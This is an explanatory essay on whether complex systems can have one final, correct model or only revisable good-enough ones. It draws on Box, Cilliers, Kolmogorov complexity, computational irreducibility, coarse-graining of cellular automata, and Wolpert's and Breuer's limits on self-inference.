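# Can there be one right model of a complex world, or only good enough models that keep being revised?

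## The argument and the words it uses

A model is anything that people use to answer questions about something else, such as an equation, a description, a simulation or a picture. Weather forecasters use models of the atmosphere, central banks use models of the economy, and walkers use maps. Philosophers of science disagree about where improving such models leads. Some expect inquiry to converge, however slowly, on one correct account of each part of nature. Others argue that the world is too complex for that and the people who describe it are too much a part of it. They think it is realistic to keep revising models that are good enough and to state what those models leave out.

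The argument for endless revision belongs to epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge. It has five steps:

1. The world is too complex for anyone to capture it whole in a model.
2. The people who make models are part of the world they are modelling.
3. So a final model is out of the question.
4. Models that people go on revising, and whose gaps they state openly, can still guide belief and action.
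5. So people should prefer such models to the pursuit of a final one.

Neither inference marked by "so" follows from the earlier steps alone. Step 3 moves from the world as a whole to models in general, but most models are about something much smaller than the world. Noughts and crosses, for example, has 255,168 possible games. A computer can list them all, and the list will be complete and never need revising. Anyone who thinks final models are impossible therefore has to say for which parts of the world. Step 5 needs the extra premise that pursuing a final model gets in the way of making good revisable ones. That premise may be false. A proofreader who aims for a page without misprints may never achieve it, but may still catch more misprints than a colleague who aims for a tolerable number.

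### Models and their targets

Podnieks (2018), in *Philosophy of Modeling*, returns to a definition that the computer scientist Marvin Minsky gave in 1965. For a given observer, one thing is a model of another "to the extent that" the observer can use the first to answer his or her questions about the second. Minsky included the observer because he thought that any attempt to leave out the investigator's intentions ends in circularity or ambiguity. The words "to the extent that" make being a model a matter of degree.

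Nobody can judge a model without knowing which questions it is meant to answer. A railway diagram that puts the stations in the right order but gets the distances wrong helps a passenger who is counting stops and misleads a surveyor. Likewise, "good enough" means accurate enough, in the respects that matter, for a stated purpose.

A model's target is the thing the model is about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* describes a target as a selected part or aspect of the world, such as a gas, a bridge, or a population of predators and their prey. Selecting a target is already a simplification, because it leaves out most of the world before the modeller writes the first equation.

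### What "final" could mean

A final model would have four properties, and people who argue about final models often have only one or two of them in mind.

| Property | A final model would | A case with this property that lacks another |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | leave out nothing about its target | A list of every resident of a town, with some ages wrong, is complete as a list but not exact |
| Exact | contain no error, however small | "This carton holds twelve eggs" is exact but not complete |
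| Unique | be the only correct model of its target, rewordings aside | The correct list of a parliament's members is unique but not permanent |
| Permanent | never need revision | Two flat maps of a globe, one true to angles and the other to areas, are permanent but not unique |

No flat map of a sphere can preserve both angles and areas everywhere. This is a fact of geometry, so no discovery will ever let one of the two maps replace the other. Someone who believes in a single right model has a good reply: a globe preserves both. Other models that can't be combined in one kind of representation might likewise be combined in a richer one.

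Completeness and exactness are the pair most easily confused. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes leaving something out from getting something wrong. A description that omits a planet's colour is true as far as it goes, but a model that treats an ice rink as frictionless is false, because real ice has a little friction. In practice, models tend to do both. The encyclopedia's example of pure omission is a model of the solar system that tracks only the planets' positions, but it later uses the same model as an example of distortion, because the model also treats the planets as perfect spheres. Omission can also cause error. If an astronomer leaves out a neighbouring planet whose pull is large enough to matter, the model will give the wrong position for the planet under study. So incompleteness implies inexactness only when the missing things affect the things the model includes.

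### The map as large as the country

In his novel *Sylvie and Bruno Concluded* (1893), Lewis Carroll jokes about whether a complete model would be worth having. A traveller from a distant land says that its map-makers drew six yards of map to each mile of ground, then a hundred yards, and finally a full mile. Nobody ever unfolded this last map. Farmers complained that it would shut out the sun, so people went back to consulting the ground itself, which the traveller says served almost as well.

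*Of Exactitude in Science*, by Borges and Bioy Casares, retells the joke as history. The geographers of an empire produce a map that matches the empire point for point, later generations leave it out in the weather, and beggars and animals shelter under the scraps. In one English translation, those later generations find the map "cumbersome". In Andrew Hurley's translation of Borges, *On Exactitude in Science*, they find it "Useless", which is a different complaint, because a useless map would be no help even if it were easy to handle.

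Minsky's definition explains the harsher word. People use a model because its target is too large, distant, slow or dangerous to consult directly, so a model that was just as hard to consult would not help them. The physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth and the mathematician Norbert Wiener made the same point in 1945 when they joked that the best material model of a cat is another cat, or "preferably the same cat". BioMed Central's *How to model a cat and how not* (2014) revisits the remark, and Podnieks quotes more of the serious position behind it. Rosenblueth and Wiener held that no substantial part of the universe is simple enough for people to grasp without replacing it with something simpler, and that science has only partial models to work with because the human mind is finite. They added that saying so was not defeatist.

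The story proves less than people sometimes think. Even a map that matches the surface of a country point for point is incomplete, because it omits the soil underneath. Much of the trouble also comes from the map being on paper. A digital archive with the same detail and a good search function would be very useful, although its users would look at extracts, each of them an incomplete model. The story gives a reason not to want a complete model as a working tool, but no reason to think that models cannot be exact, unique or permanent. Nor does it count against an accurate plan of a single street.

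### Three ways to deny that there is a final model

"Out of the question" in step 3 is ambiguous. It may mean:

- No such model exists. There is no largest prime number, and nobody will find one however long they search.
- Such a model could exist, but nobody can reach it. A full record of where every grain of sand on Earth lay at noon yesterday would be true, and nobody could compile it.
- Somebody might reach it, but nobody could recognise it. A guess at the number of hairs on Julius Caesar's head on the day he died might be correct, and no one could tell.

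Science may be in the same position as the person guessing about Caesar. Norton, in *Inductive Fallibilism*, writes of the "opacity of truth", meaning that someone can believe a true statement about the world but cannot be certain that it is true, because the only ways to check it are fallible.

Denying that a final model exists is a stronger claim than denying that anyone could reach or recognise one. If no final model exists, nobody can reach one, but the difficulty of recognising one is no evidence that it doesn't exist. These claims also have different practical consequences. If there is no final model, searching for one is a waste of effort. If there is one but it is out of reach, it still makes sense to ask which of two models is closer to it. If people may already be using the right model without knowing it, it is sensible to keep testing it and change it only when a test gives reason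 to.

### Box, Heylighen and Cilliers

The argument's best-known slogan, "all models are wrong," comes from the British statistician George Box. In a 1976 paper, *Science and Statistics*, he concluded from it that scientists cannot obtain a correct model by adding more and more detail, but can let the errors of each version guide the next. Taken literally, the slogan means that no exact model exists, though there could still be one truth from which every model departs.

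Heylighen (1993) makes a related claim in *The Principle of Incomplete Knowledge*: "The model embodied in a control system is necessarily ..." The language comes from cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines, organisms and societies. A control system keeps some condition steady against disturbances, as a thermostat does with room temperature.

Heylighen derives the principle from several others. Heisenberg's uncertainty principle limits the information that a system can get. Because light has a finite speed, information is slightly out of date when it arrives. Heylighen takes from Herbert Simon the point that decision-makers in real situations never have everything they would need to make the best decision. A generalisation of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, a result about the limits of formal proof, implies that no system can represent itself completely, so none can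 fully know how its own actions will come back to disturb it. More broadly, Heylighen argues that a model has to be simpler than its target, because otherwise trying things out in the model would take as long as trying them in the world, and the system could anticipate nothing. Heylighen adds that models arise by blind variation, or trial and error without foresight, which is unlikely to produce a complete picture of an infinitely complex environment.

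Some of these supports are stronger than others. The delay of light makes knowledge late, but a late report can still be accurate about where a star was five years ago. Simon's point concerns decision-makers' circumstances, which can improve. The requirement of speed seems stronger. A full-scale map takes up too much space to be useful, and a model can likewise take too much time, as when a simulation of tomorrow's weather finishes the day after tomorrow. Still, the requirement applies only to models that people use to act ahead of events, and a historian reconstructing a battle has no such deadline. A simpler model also need not be much less accurate. Astronomers can work out the date of an eclipse centuries ahead while ignoring nearly everything about the Moon except its motion. Heylighen's principle gives reason to doubt that a model can be complete, but it leaves open whether there is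 one correct account, of which every control system holds a fragment.

*Why We Cannot Know Complex Things Completely* (2002), by the South African philosopher Paul Cilliers, combines the two premises about complexity and about the modeller's place in the world. Cilliers argued that because people are "simultaneously in the world and reflecting on the world", with finite means and in real time, they have to reduce complexity before they can understand anything. He held that there would be no knowledge at all without limits, so he saw them as more than a regrettable shortage of capacity.

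Cilliers cautions against claiming too much knowledge from models of complex systems. A simulation can be as complicated as the system it models, and anyone who wants to learn from it has to interpret it, which means simplifying again. He still admires the results of such modelling and wants people to try new approaches. He considers it hubris to claim that science is ending, with the fundamental theories mostly in place and only derivative work left, and defeatism to claim that the human sciences are too complex to make fundamental advances. The limits on our knowledge can move as perspectives and methods change, though there will always be some.

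Cilliers denies that anyone can have complete knowledge of a complex system, but he says his main argument is not that such systems are metaphysically unknowable. He might have objected to separating these two claims so neatly, since he also distrusted any sharp line between the world and descriptions of it.

### Monism, pluralism and fallibilism

Monists and pluralists disagree about how many correct accounts of the world there are. Longino, in *How Values Can Be Good for Science*, defines monism as the view that every natural process has exactly one correct account, and that all the correct accounts can form part of a single consistent and comprehensive account of the natural world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Pluralism* (2021) adds that science ultimately aims to establish that account. Monists are thus committed to a unique and complete account as the goal of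 inquiry, but they need not think that any current theory is exact or permanent.

Pluralism, as Longino defines it, allows a process to have more than one correct account, especially when the process is complex, and does not require the accounts to fit together. This is still a form of realism, because the accounts are correct about a real world rather than convenient fictions. A collection of essays that Longino edited with Stephen Kellert and C. Kenneth Waters in 2006 starts from a more modest "general idea", quoted in Metapsychology's review *Scientific Pluralism*, that for some phenomena no single theory can explain everything and no single approach can investigate everything. Even this modest version conflicts with monism, because monism is a claim about every natural process and one exception would refute it. A pluralist can still accept that many things have a single right account.

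The number of models now in use does not settle whether there can be one right model. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers regard competing explanations as a temporary arrangement that keeps several lines of research open until scientists identify the right one. A monist can accept this view. Strict pluralism is the view that some parts of nature will always need several models that nobody can merge into one. Longino thinks that no one can settle by reasoning in advance whether the world is like that, and wants a theory of knowledge that presupposes neither answer.

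Fallibilism concerns how secure beliefs can be, and holds that any belief may turn out to be wrong. The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce coined the term, though people often associate it more strongly with Karl Popper, as Harman (2024) notes in *Weird Fallibilism*. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, fallibilism does not mean that all scientific beliefs are false, since the ending "-ible" conveys only a possibility. Rescher (1998), in *Fallibilism*, expects many theoretical beliefs in science to prove false, but treats scientific knowledge as available and provisional. Fallibilism is weaker than Box's slogan, because a fallibilist can believe that a certain model is exactly right while accepting that this belief could be mistaken. Fallibilism also need not make anyone less confident. In Norton's next chapter, *Empiricism, Epistemology and the Gettier Problem*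 (2026), the fallibility of evidence does not compromise the authority of well-supported science, and step 4 of the argument depends on a similar claim.

Popper's followers in West Germany made pluralism a crucial part of an undogmatic fallibilism, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. But a fallibilist can equally be a monist. A detective may be sure that exactly one person committed the murder and still regard every accusation, including the current one, as open to correction.

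In 1966, the East German philosopher Georg Klaus used mathematics to describe how there could be both one truth and endless revision. According to Podnieks, Klaus imagined a series of models S₁, S₂, S₃ and so on, each somebody's limited, subjective picture of the same objective system O. Klaus concluded that if the models keep improving, then lim Sᵢ = O, meaning that they converge on the system as it really is. No model has to be final. The numbers 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 and so on approach 1 although none of them is 1, and a monist can hold that theories approach the truth in the same way.

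Improvement alone does not support Klaus's conclusion, however. Errors of 1.1, 1.01, 1.001 and so on shrink at every step but never fall below 1, so a series of models can improve forever and still stay at least that far from its target. The German philosopher Herbert Stachowiak, who examined Klaus's reasoning in 1973, was willing to accept a single reality behind converging research as a hypothesis or an aid to orientation, but he did not see how adding up many relative truths could produce an absolute one.

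## What the world's complexity rules out

The argument for endless revision begins with the premise that the world is too complex for any model to capture completely. That could mean that no complete description of the world is much shorter than the world itself. It could mean that nobody can find out what a process will do without going through every step. Or it could mean that everything interacts with everything else, so nobody can describe one part properly on its own. People often treat these claims as one, but they need different evidence and have different consequences.

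### Descriptions that nobody can shorten

Kolmogorov complexity, which the Soviet mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov proposed in the 1960s, measures how far a description can be shortened. For a record written as a string of 0s and 1s, the Kolmogorov complexity, K, is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that prints the string and then stops. A million repetitions of "01" have a very small K, because the program needs only the pattern and the count. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a K of about a million, because the program has to contain the tosses themselves.

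K depends slightly on the programming language. But a program written in one language will run in another with a translator in front of it, so changing languages changes K by at most the length of the translator, however long the string is.

A counting proof shows that short descriptions are rare. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits. To shorten one of them by more than 10 bits, a programmer needs a program of at most n − 11 bits. The number of such programs is

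1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ⁿ⁻¹¹ = 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ − 1,

and each program prints at most one string. So fewer than 1 string in 1,024 can shrink by more than 10 bits, and fewer than 1 in a million by more than 20.

No future method will get around this proof, but it doesn't show which real things are incompressible. It counts all possible strings equally, and the records people make are not a random sample of them. Photographs, for example, compress well because neighbouring points tend to have similar colours.

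Van Der Merwe (2021), in *On Paul Cilliers' Approach to Complexity*, quotes Cilliers as calling complexity "incompressible", and sums up his view as holding that if a simple model could replace a system, the system was not complex to begin with. That makes the claim that complex systems are incompressible true by definition. It doesn't help anyone decide whether an economy or a brain is complex in this sense, and the fact that a system looks complex is poor evidence that it is.

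Rule 30, one of the elementary cellular automata, shows why. These automata are rows of black and white cells that change in steps. A cell's next colour depends only on its own colour and the colours of its two neighbours. Three cells can have eight combinations of colours, and a rule sets the next colour for each combination, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules. Under rule 30, a cell's next colour is black if its left neighbour is black and the other two cells are white, or if its left neighbour is white and at least one of the others is black.

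The physicist Stephen Wolfram has studied what happens when the row starts with a single black cell. In *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes* (2019), he writes that the successive colours of that cell look random. A billion steps produce 500,025,038 blacks and 499,974,962 whites, with no repeating cycle. A program of a few lines can print all billion bits, because it needs only the eight answers, the single black cell and the number of steps. Yet someone who received the bits without the rule might well call them incompressible.

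The same reasoning applies to any law. If a law L turns a starting state s₀ into a state sₜ after t steps, then

K(sₜ) ≤ K(L) + K(s₀) + K(t) + a small overhead for fitting the parts together.

Thirty bits are enough to write any number up to a billion, so K(t) adds little to the description. A state that a short law produces from a simple start therefore has a short description, however complicated it looks. But the start matters as much as the law. The air in a room may obey simple laws, but nobody has a short description of where every molecule was an hour ago, so their positions now are probably incompressible too. If the law involves chance, its random outcomes also lengthen the description.

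Even an incompressible record has a complete and exact description, which is the record itself. But that description is as long as the record, just as the map in Carroll's joke is as large as the country. People also rarely need to recover every bit. An engineer who wants to know the pressure in a tank doesn't need the positions of the molecules.

### Processes without a shortcut

A short description can still be slow to use. Following rule 30 step by step to find the colour of the centre cell after a million steps takes roughly a trillion cell updates. Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if there is no way to learn its outcome much faster than by running it. He has suggested that such processes are common in nature and explain why complex systems are so hard to predict. An irreducible process is slow to predict even when its starting values are known perfectly, which distinguishes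 irreducibility from chaos, the rapid growth of small errors in those values.

The qualification "much quicker" matters because every one-dimensional cellular automaton, even rule 30, can be sped up somewhat. *Fast Simulation of Cellular Automata by Self-Composition* (Natal and Al-saadi, 2024) does this by combining an automaton's rule with itself, so that one step of the larger rule replaces several steps of the original. The number of steps combined grows only with the logarithm of the length of the run, so the saving is modest. Some rules allow far better shortcuts. Rule 90 produces a regular nested pattern, and the effort of finding any one cell grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

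Zwirn (2023), in *Explaining Emergence*, gives a stricter definition. Roughly, a function is irreducible if every program that computes its nth value must pass through intermediate results from which another program could quickly recover all the earlier values. Zwirn has several candidates, but reports that nobody has proved that any function meets the definition. Wolfram has offered $10,000 to anyone who settles whether finding the nth cell in rule 30's centre column always takes effort at least proportional to n. The question was still open in October 2026, according to *Rule 30* on the website Wolfram · Collatz · Mahler.

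The physicists Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, do treat one elementary automaton, rule 110, as a proven case of computational irreducibility, because it is universal: with the right starting row, it can carry out any computation that a computer can. They and Zwirn use different definitions. Universality implies that no method can answer every question about the automaton's endless future, such as whether a given pattern will ever die out, but it doesn't rule out a quick way to find the state after a million steps. *On Principles of Emergent Organization* (2023) offers a reason to think there is no quick way, but it assumes that some manageable problems can't be solved drastically faster by many processors working in parallel, which most computer scientists believe but none has proved.

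Beliefs of this kind have been wrong before. Wolfram recalls that until the 1990s, people assumed nobody could compute the nth digit of π without computing all the earlier ones. In 1995 Simon Plouffe found a way to skip the earlier digits, although the effort still grows at least in proportion to n.

A more important assumption was refuted in October 2026. It concerned 3-SAT, a puzzle in which a solver must set n switches on or off to satisfy a list of conditions, each of which offers three alternatives (for example, "switch 1 is on, or switch 4 is off, or switch 7 is on"). Checking every setting takes 2ⁿ tries. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which dates from 1999, held that every method needs at least 2ᶜⁿ steps for some fixed c greater than zero, so that each extra switch multiplies the work by at least a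 fixed factor in the long run. Computer scientists had used the hypothesis to derive the difficulty of many other problems. OpenAI then published an algorithm whose exponent grows like n log log n / √(log n), an ever smaller fraction of n, along with a computer-checked proof. Anthropic published its own refutation, and by the end of November Cook (2026) had reported a simpler one in *An elementary refutation of ETH*.

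None of this makes any automaton easier to predict, but it does show that experts' failure to find a shortcut is weak evidence that none exists. However, a shortcut can exist and still be useless. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that OpenAI's algorithm tries every setting unless the puzzle has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ switches and conditions, far more than any computer could store. A faster method turned out to exist, but there may still be none that anyone can use. People who cite irreducibility as a practical obstacle need only this weaker claim.

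### Simple models of irreducible systems

Suppose that many natural processes are irreducible anyway. It would be natural to conclude that only a full simulation can predict them. Israeli and Goldenfeld tested this in 2004 by trying to build simpler models of all 256 elementary automata. They divided the row into blocks of N cells and looked for a way P of replacing each block with a single coarse cell. A replacement succeeded only if they could find a new rule B such that, for every starting row a,

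P(the row that A produces from a in N steps) = the row that B produces from P(a) in one step.

So running the original automaton and then blurring the result has to give the same row as blurring the starting row and then running the new rule. Israeli and Goldenfeld required the two results to match exactly.

Rule 146 is a good example, because its patterns look random. Israeli and Goldenfeld took blocks of three cells and made a coarse cell black only if all three were black. The coarse row then follows rule 128, under which a cell stays black only if it and both its neighbours are black. Rule 128 is very easy to predict, since solid black areas shrink steadily from both ends. For example, if nine black cells fill three blocks, with white cells on either side, we can tell without simulating the fine pattern that one black block will be left after three steps of rule 146 and none after six.

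Israeli and Goldenfeld coarse-grained 240 of the 256 rules. The other 16 were rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 and their versions with left and right or black and white swapped. They did not know whether these 16 rules cannot be coarse-grained at all or whether their computers were too slow to find a way. Song and Grochow (2020) used a faster method, described in *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*, to look for simpler elementary rules at every block size up to seven. They estimated that this search would have taken about 10²⁷ years with the old method. They found nothing for the 16 either, and left open whether larger blocks would work.

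The figure of 240 overstates the method's power, because some of the successes have almost no content. Under Rule 110, the block 01010 can appear only in the starting row. If that block counts as black and every other block of five as white, the coarse row is all white after one step and stays white. This model is exact but useless for nearly every purpose. Rule 146 is more interesting, but nobody has proved that it is irreducible.

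In 2006, Israeli and Goldenfeld added a better example in *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*. It is a universal automaton with 14 colours, designed by Albert and Culik. The design leaves some entries in the rule table blank, and Israeli and Goldenfeld filled them in so that cells keep their colour in those cases. They could then track three kinds of lasting structure in the automaton with a four-colour model in which nothing ever changes. So even when no general method can predict an automaton's future, some of its features can be predicted exactly.

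Israeli and Goldenfeld also suggested why coarse-graining works so often. With blocks of seven cells, a full table of how each block changes contains about 14.7 million bits, yet the original rule's eight outputs determine all of them. They conjecture that this extreme compressibility makes simple large-scale models possible. The conjecture is unproved, but their results fit it. With blocks of two cells, they could coarse-grain about a third of the elementary rules to two colours. When they tried the same thing on four-colour rules picked at random, about one attempt in 16 million succeeded.

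### Systems with open boundaries

Cilliers was mainly concerned with systems such as languages and economies, which are much harder to isolate than an automaton. They exchange matter, energy or information with their surroundings, and it is often hard to say where they end. Cilliers pointed out that every component of a richly connected system is only a short route from the outside, so the boundary is, in his phrase, "folded in".

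Cilliers also held that things get their meaning from their relations to other things, and that there are potentially infinitely many of these relations. He therefore thought that knowledge needs limits, because anyone who had to take account of every relation first would never understand anything. So understanding always takes place in a context that includes some relations and leaves out others.

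A model of an open system almost certainly leaves something out. *General complexity*, by Woermann, Human and Preiser, makes the stronger claims that modelling "necessarily implies a reduction (and therefore a distortion)" of the system, and that objective knowledge of complex systems is impossible. But a reduction is not always a distortion. Rule 128 leaves out nearly everything about rule 146, yet it always correctly predicts when the solid black blocks disappear.

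A system's openness to outside influence doesn't by itself make a model's omissions harmful, either. Any stretch of cells in a cellular automaton is open to influence from both sides. But the influence travels at most one cell per step, so a cell more than 100 places away can't affect the stretch for 100 steps. Many physical influences fade with distance, so an engineer can ignore Jupiter's pull on a bridge and can calculate how small the resulting error is.

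So Cilliers's followers still have to show that the missing influences matter for the question at hand. This is plausible for some systems, such as banks. A rumour that starts on another continent can cause a run on a local bank within hours, so the bank's managers cannot safely ignore everything beyond a certain distance.

Cilliers was partly answering the philosopher Lee McIntyre, who had argued in 1998 that complexity belongs to descriptions and not to things. In the passages that Cilliers quotes, McIntyre writes that complex systems are complex only "as described", so some "redescription" could always reveal simpler regularities. McIntyre saw no fundamental limit to understanding such systems and thought science should look for these better descriptions. In astronomy, for example, Mars sometimes appears from the Earth to turn back and make a loop in the sky, but its path around the Sun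 can be described more simply as close to an ellipse.

Cilliers found this argument useful in general but thought McIntyre could not both separate the world sharply from descriptions of it and insist that science is about the world. If there are infinitely many ways to describe one world, Cilliers said, McIntyre will have trouble avoiding relativism, the view that no description is really better than another. McIntyre's defence was that nature rules out infinitely many other descriptions.

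The work on automata supports that defence. Blocks of three cells can be coloured black or white in 254 ways, excluding the two that give every block the same colour. The rule of the original automaton determines which of them work, and more than one may. Rule 184 is a simple model of single-lane traffic in which a car moves forward if the space ahead is empty. Israeli and Goldenfeld sorted pairs of spaces into empty, half full and full, and got an exact three-colour model of open road, flowing traffic and jams. They got other exact models of the same road from larger blocks. They concluded that the choice of a large-scale description is partly subjective and partly determined by the system.

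McIntyre's "always" is still too strong. Redescribing something without losing information means changing languages, which can shorten a random string by no more than the length of the translator. A language could have a single word for the whole string, but its dictionary would then have to contain the string. A redescription that leaves out details, as coarse-graining does, can be much shorter, but it is incomplete, as Cilliers said it would be.

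Cilliers held that no model of a complex system is the only correct one, but he also recommended neural networks, webs of simple units that adjust their connections as they learn, as the best way to model such systems. Van Der Merwe considers these views incompatible. They can be compatible, because people can rank models without believing in a final one, just as seven is greater than five although there is no greatest number. Van Der Merwe's stronger objection is that neural networks also simplify the systems they model, so if simplifying is a "seriously flawed" strategy, Cilliers's preferred method is flawed too.

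### Complex states and simple laws

All three arguments mainly concern whether a final model could be complete, and each applies only under a certain condition. If a target's state is incompressible, no complete model of it can be much shorter than the full record. If a process is irreducible, no model can produce its whole outcome much faster than the process itself does. If a system is open, no model can cover everything that affects it without including its surroundings, and a modeller who keeps adding surroundings may end up modelling the whole universe.

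The arguments are much weaker against the other three properties. An incomplete model can be exact, and an exact coarse-graining is also permanent, because it follows logically from the rule. A change of context may lead people to stop asking the question a model answers, but that doesn't make the answer wrong. The several models of rule 184 do count against the idea that a target has only one correct model at a given scale, though a monist can correctly reply that in this case they are all partial views of a single rule.

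For the automata, that single rule describes completely and exactly how each row leads to the next. Nobody knows a quick way to find a distant row of rule 30, but its law fits in eight bits. So the complexity of the world's states doesn't rule out simple, exact laws. It isn't evidence for them either, because a long and messy law could produce states that look just as complex. As Zwirn points out, people know the rules of a cellular automaton before they start, but they know almost nothing about the rules they would have to simulate to reproduce life or consciousness. Scientists usually have to guess the law from a limited record of states, and nothing guarantees that the law is short.

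## What the knower's place inside the world rules out

The second premise of the argument for endless revision is that the people who make models are part of the world they are modelling. Hardly anyone disputes this, but its consequences are less obvious. A complete picture of a room, hung on a wall of that room, would have to include a smaller picture of itself, which would have to include a still smaller one, and so on. Mathematicians and physicists have turned worries like this into proofs. Some of the proofs concern what observers can find out about a universe that contains them. Others, of which Gödel's is the most famous, concern what anyone can prove in a formal theory. Writers often cite both kinds of proof for the same conclusion, but the two kinds rest on different assumptions.

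### Questions that defeat any device

Wolpert (2017), in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge*, starts from what observing, predicting and remembering have in common. In each case, somebody considers a question about the world and arrives at an answer. The person and any equipment they use are part of the universe, so a full history of the universe includes both the question and the answer. Let U be the set of all histories that the laws of physics allow. An inference device is a pair of functions on U:

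- X(u) is the setup in history u, meaning the question under consideration and the state of any equipment.
- Y(u) is the answer in history u, which is 1 for yes and −1 for no. Each answer has to occur in at least one history.

Now let Γ(u) be some fact about the world, such as the weather at noon. The device infers Γ if, for every value γ that Γ can take, there is a setup x that guarantees a right answer to the question "Is Γ equal to γ?" In other words, in every history where X(u) = x,

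Y(u) = 1 if Γ(u) = γ, and Y(u) = −1 if not.

Wolpert gives an example with only three histories:

| History | Setup X | Answer Y | Fact Γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | yes | 1 |
| b | 2 | no | 1 |
| c | 1 | no | 2 |

Setup 1 occurs in histories a and c, and in both the device correctly answers "Is Γ equal to 1?" Setup 2 occurs only in history b, where the device correctly answers "no" to "Is Γ equal to 2?" So the device infers Γ. This is a fairly easy test, because setup 2 never occurs when Γ is 2, so "no" could not have been wrong. Wolpert deliberately counts answers as correct even when they are right by accident. This makes the impossibility results stronger, since a device that fails such an easy test will also fail a harder one.

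Every device fails to infer at least one fact, its own answer Y, which is 1 for yes and −1 for no. To infer Y, the device would need a setup that guarantees a right answer to "Is Y equal to −1?", which means "Will you answer no?" Answering "yes" would be wrong because the device didn't answer no, and answering "no" would be wrong because it did. Silence isn't a right answer either. For the answer to be right in every history with that setup, Y would have to equal −Y, which is impossible for 1 or −1.

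The question doesn't have to mention the device. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knew every force and position at one moment and could work out the whole future from them. Suppose this intellect lives in a clockwork universe, where different states never develop into the same state. The states in which the intellect is thinking "yes" at eleven o'clock develop into a certain set of states by noon. If the intellect must answer at eleven whether the universe will be outside that set at noon, the right answer is yes exactly when the intellect answers no. Adding a second intellect to handle the questions that defeat the first does not help, because the two together count as one device and the proof applies to the pair. Wolpert concludes that even a clockwork universe could not contain an intellect that reliably predicted its future, though the proof does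 not apply to an intellect outside the universe.

Wolpert also proved that no two distinguishable devices can infer each other. Two devices are distinguishable if every setup of one can occur together with every setup of the other. Suppose that Alice and Bob are distinguishable and that each can infer the other's answer. Then Alice has a setup that guarantees a right answer to "Is Bob's answer no?", and Bob has one that guarantees a right answer to "Is Alice's answer yes?" These setups can occur together, but Alice is right only if their answers differ and Bob is right only if they match, so one of them must be wrong. Therefore, in a group of observers who can all choose their questions independently, at most one can infer all the others' answers.

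Wolpert published earlier versions of these results in *Physical limits of inference* (2007). Their only crucial assumption is that the device is part of the universe it makes inferences about. The results hold under any laws of physics, don't depend on chaos or quantum effects, and apply however much computing power the device has, even if it could solve problems no computer can. Wolpert describes the proofs as extensions of the ancient paradox about a Cretan who says that all Cretans are liars, but he adds that the device doesn't need to be able to refer to itself. The person who chooses the question supplies the self-reference.

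The loss is small, though. Each device is certain to miss something, but the fact identified in the proof is about the device's own answers, and another device may be able to infer it. A forecaster who cannot correctly answer "Will you answer no?" may still be right about the weather every day. Wolpert also rejects an older, stronger claim that a prediction about someone's future can never allow for the effect of their hearing it, because engineers routinely allow for such effects when they design self-adjusting control systems.

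The theorems also don't count against knowing the laws of nature. Wolpert considers only facts that differ between histories, and the laws are the same in every history in U because U contains only the histories that the laws allow. If U were enlarged to include histories with other laws, the laws would differ between histories, but the proof gives no reason to think that a device couldn't infer which ones hold.

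### Observers and the states they cannot tell apart

Breuer proved in *The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements* (1995) that observers cannot distinguish all the present states of a system that contains them. The result holds in both classical and quantum physics, whether or not chance plays a part.

Whatever an observer knows at a given moment must show up in the observer's own state, for example in memories or notes. So, as Mayburov (2004) restates the theorem in *Information Systems Self-description and Quantum Measurement Problem*, an observer cannot tell apart two states of the whole system that leave the observer in the same state. Such a pair exists whenever something outside the observer can change while the observer stays the same. According to *Quantum Information and Wave function Collapse* (2008), every nontrivial case has at least one such pair.

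Imagine a guard in a room with a lamp. The guard has a card with one box on it and ticks the box when the lamp is on. Suppose, to keep the example small, that nothing else about the room or the guard can vary. The room then has four possible states:

| | Box ticked | Box blank |
|---|---|---|
| **Lamp on** | The guard's record is right | The guard has not noticed yet |
| **Lamp off** | The guard has not noticed yet | The guard's record is right |

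The guard has two states, ticked and blank. Both states in the right-hand column leave the card blank, so the guard cannot tell them apart. A bigger card doesn't help, because the card is part of the room. With ten boxes, the guard has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible states, but the room now has 2,048. Each box the guard adds doubles the room's states as well as the guard's.

Counting works only for finite systems, but the reasoning about pairs of states does not depend on counting. Even a guard with an infinitely large card could not distinguish two states of the room if the card was the same in both.

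The previous section's arguments about complexity apply only to targets that are hard to compress, slow to compute or open to outside influence. Breuer's theorem applies even to a closed room with a lamp in it, so it gives a more general reason why an observer inside a target cannot have a complete model of the target's present state. The theorem doesn't stop the guard from knowing about everything else. A guard who glances at the lamp every second will nearly always have the right record, and a colleague watching from outside can tell all four states apart. The colleague will face the same problem with any larger system that the colleague is part of.

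Aerts (2018), in *Undecidable classical properties of observers*, reaches a similar conclusion in a different way. Aerts assumes that an observer who can test perfectly for a property can also test for its opposite, by swapping yes and no. A diagonal argument, which like Wolpert's proof makes an answer contradict itself, then shows that observers cannot perfectly observe some of their own yes-or-no properties. So no observer can perfectly observe their own state.

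Measuring something can also disturb it. In classical physics there is no lower limit to the disturbance. *Reflexive measurements, self-inspection and self-representation* (Svozil, 2016) illustrates this with two coupled pendulums. If the pendulum that does the measuring is very light and the other is very heavy, the heavy one's motion hardly changes. In quantum physics the measuring device and the measured object have to exchange at least one quantum, the smallest possible amount, so the disturbance has a lower limit. This limit affects both whether a model of a state can be exact and whether it can be complete. But physicists derive the limit from a law they can write down, so it is hardly evidence that nobody can know the law.

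Some philosophers draw a much bigger conclusion. In *The 'No-Jootsing Theorem' and the Nature of Consciousness*, Rickles argues that knowing always separates a knower from what is known, so nobody can know a whole that includes themselves. ("Jootsing" is Douglas Hofstadter's word for jumping out of the system.) This much is close to Breuer, but Rickles also denies that there is any objective way the world is, and says that no number of relative truths will ever add up to an absolute one.

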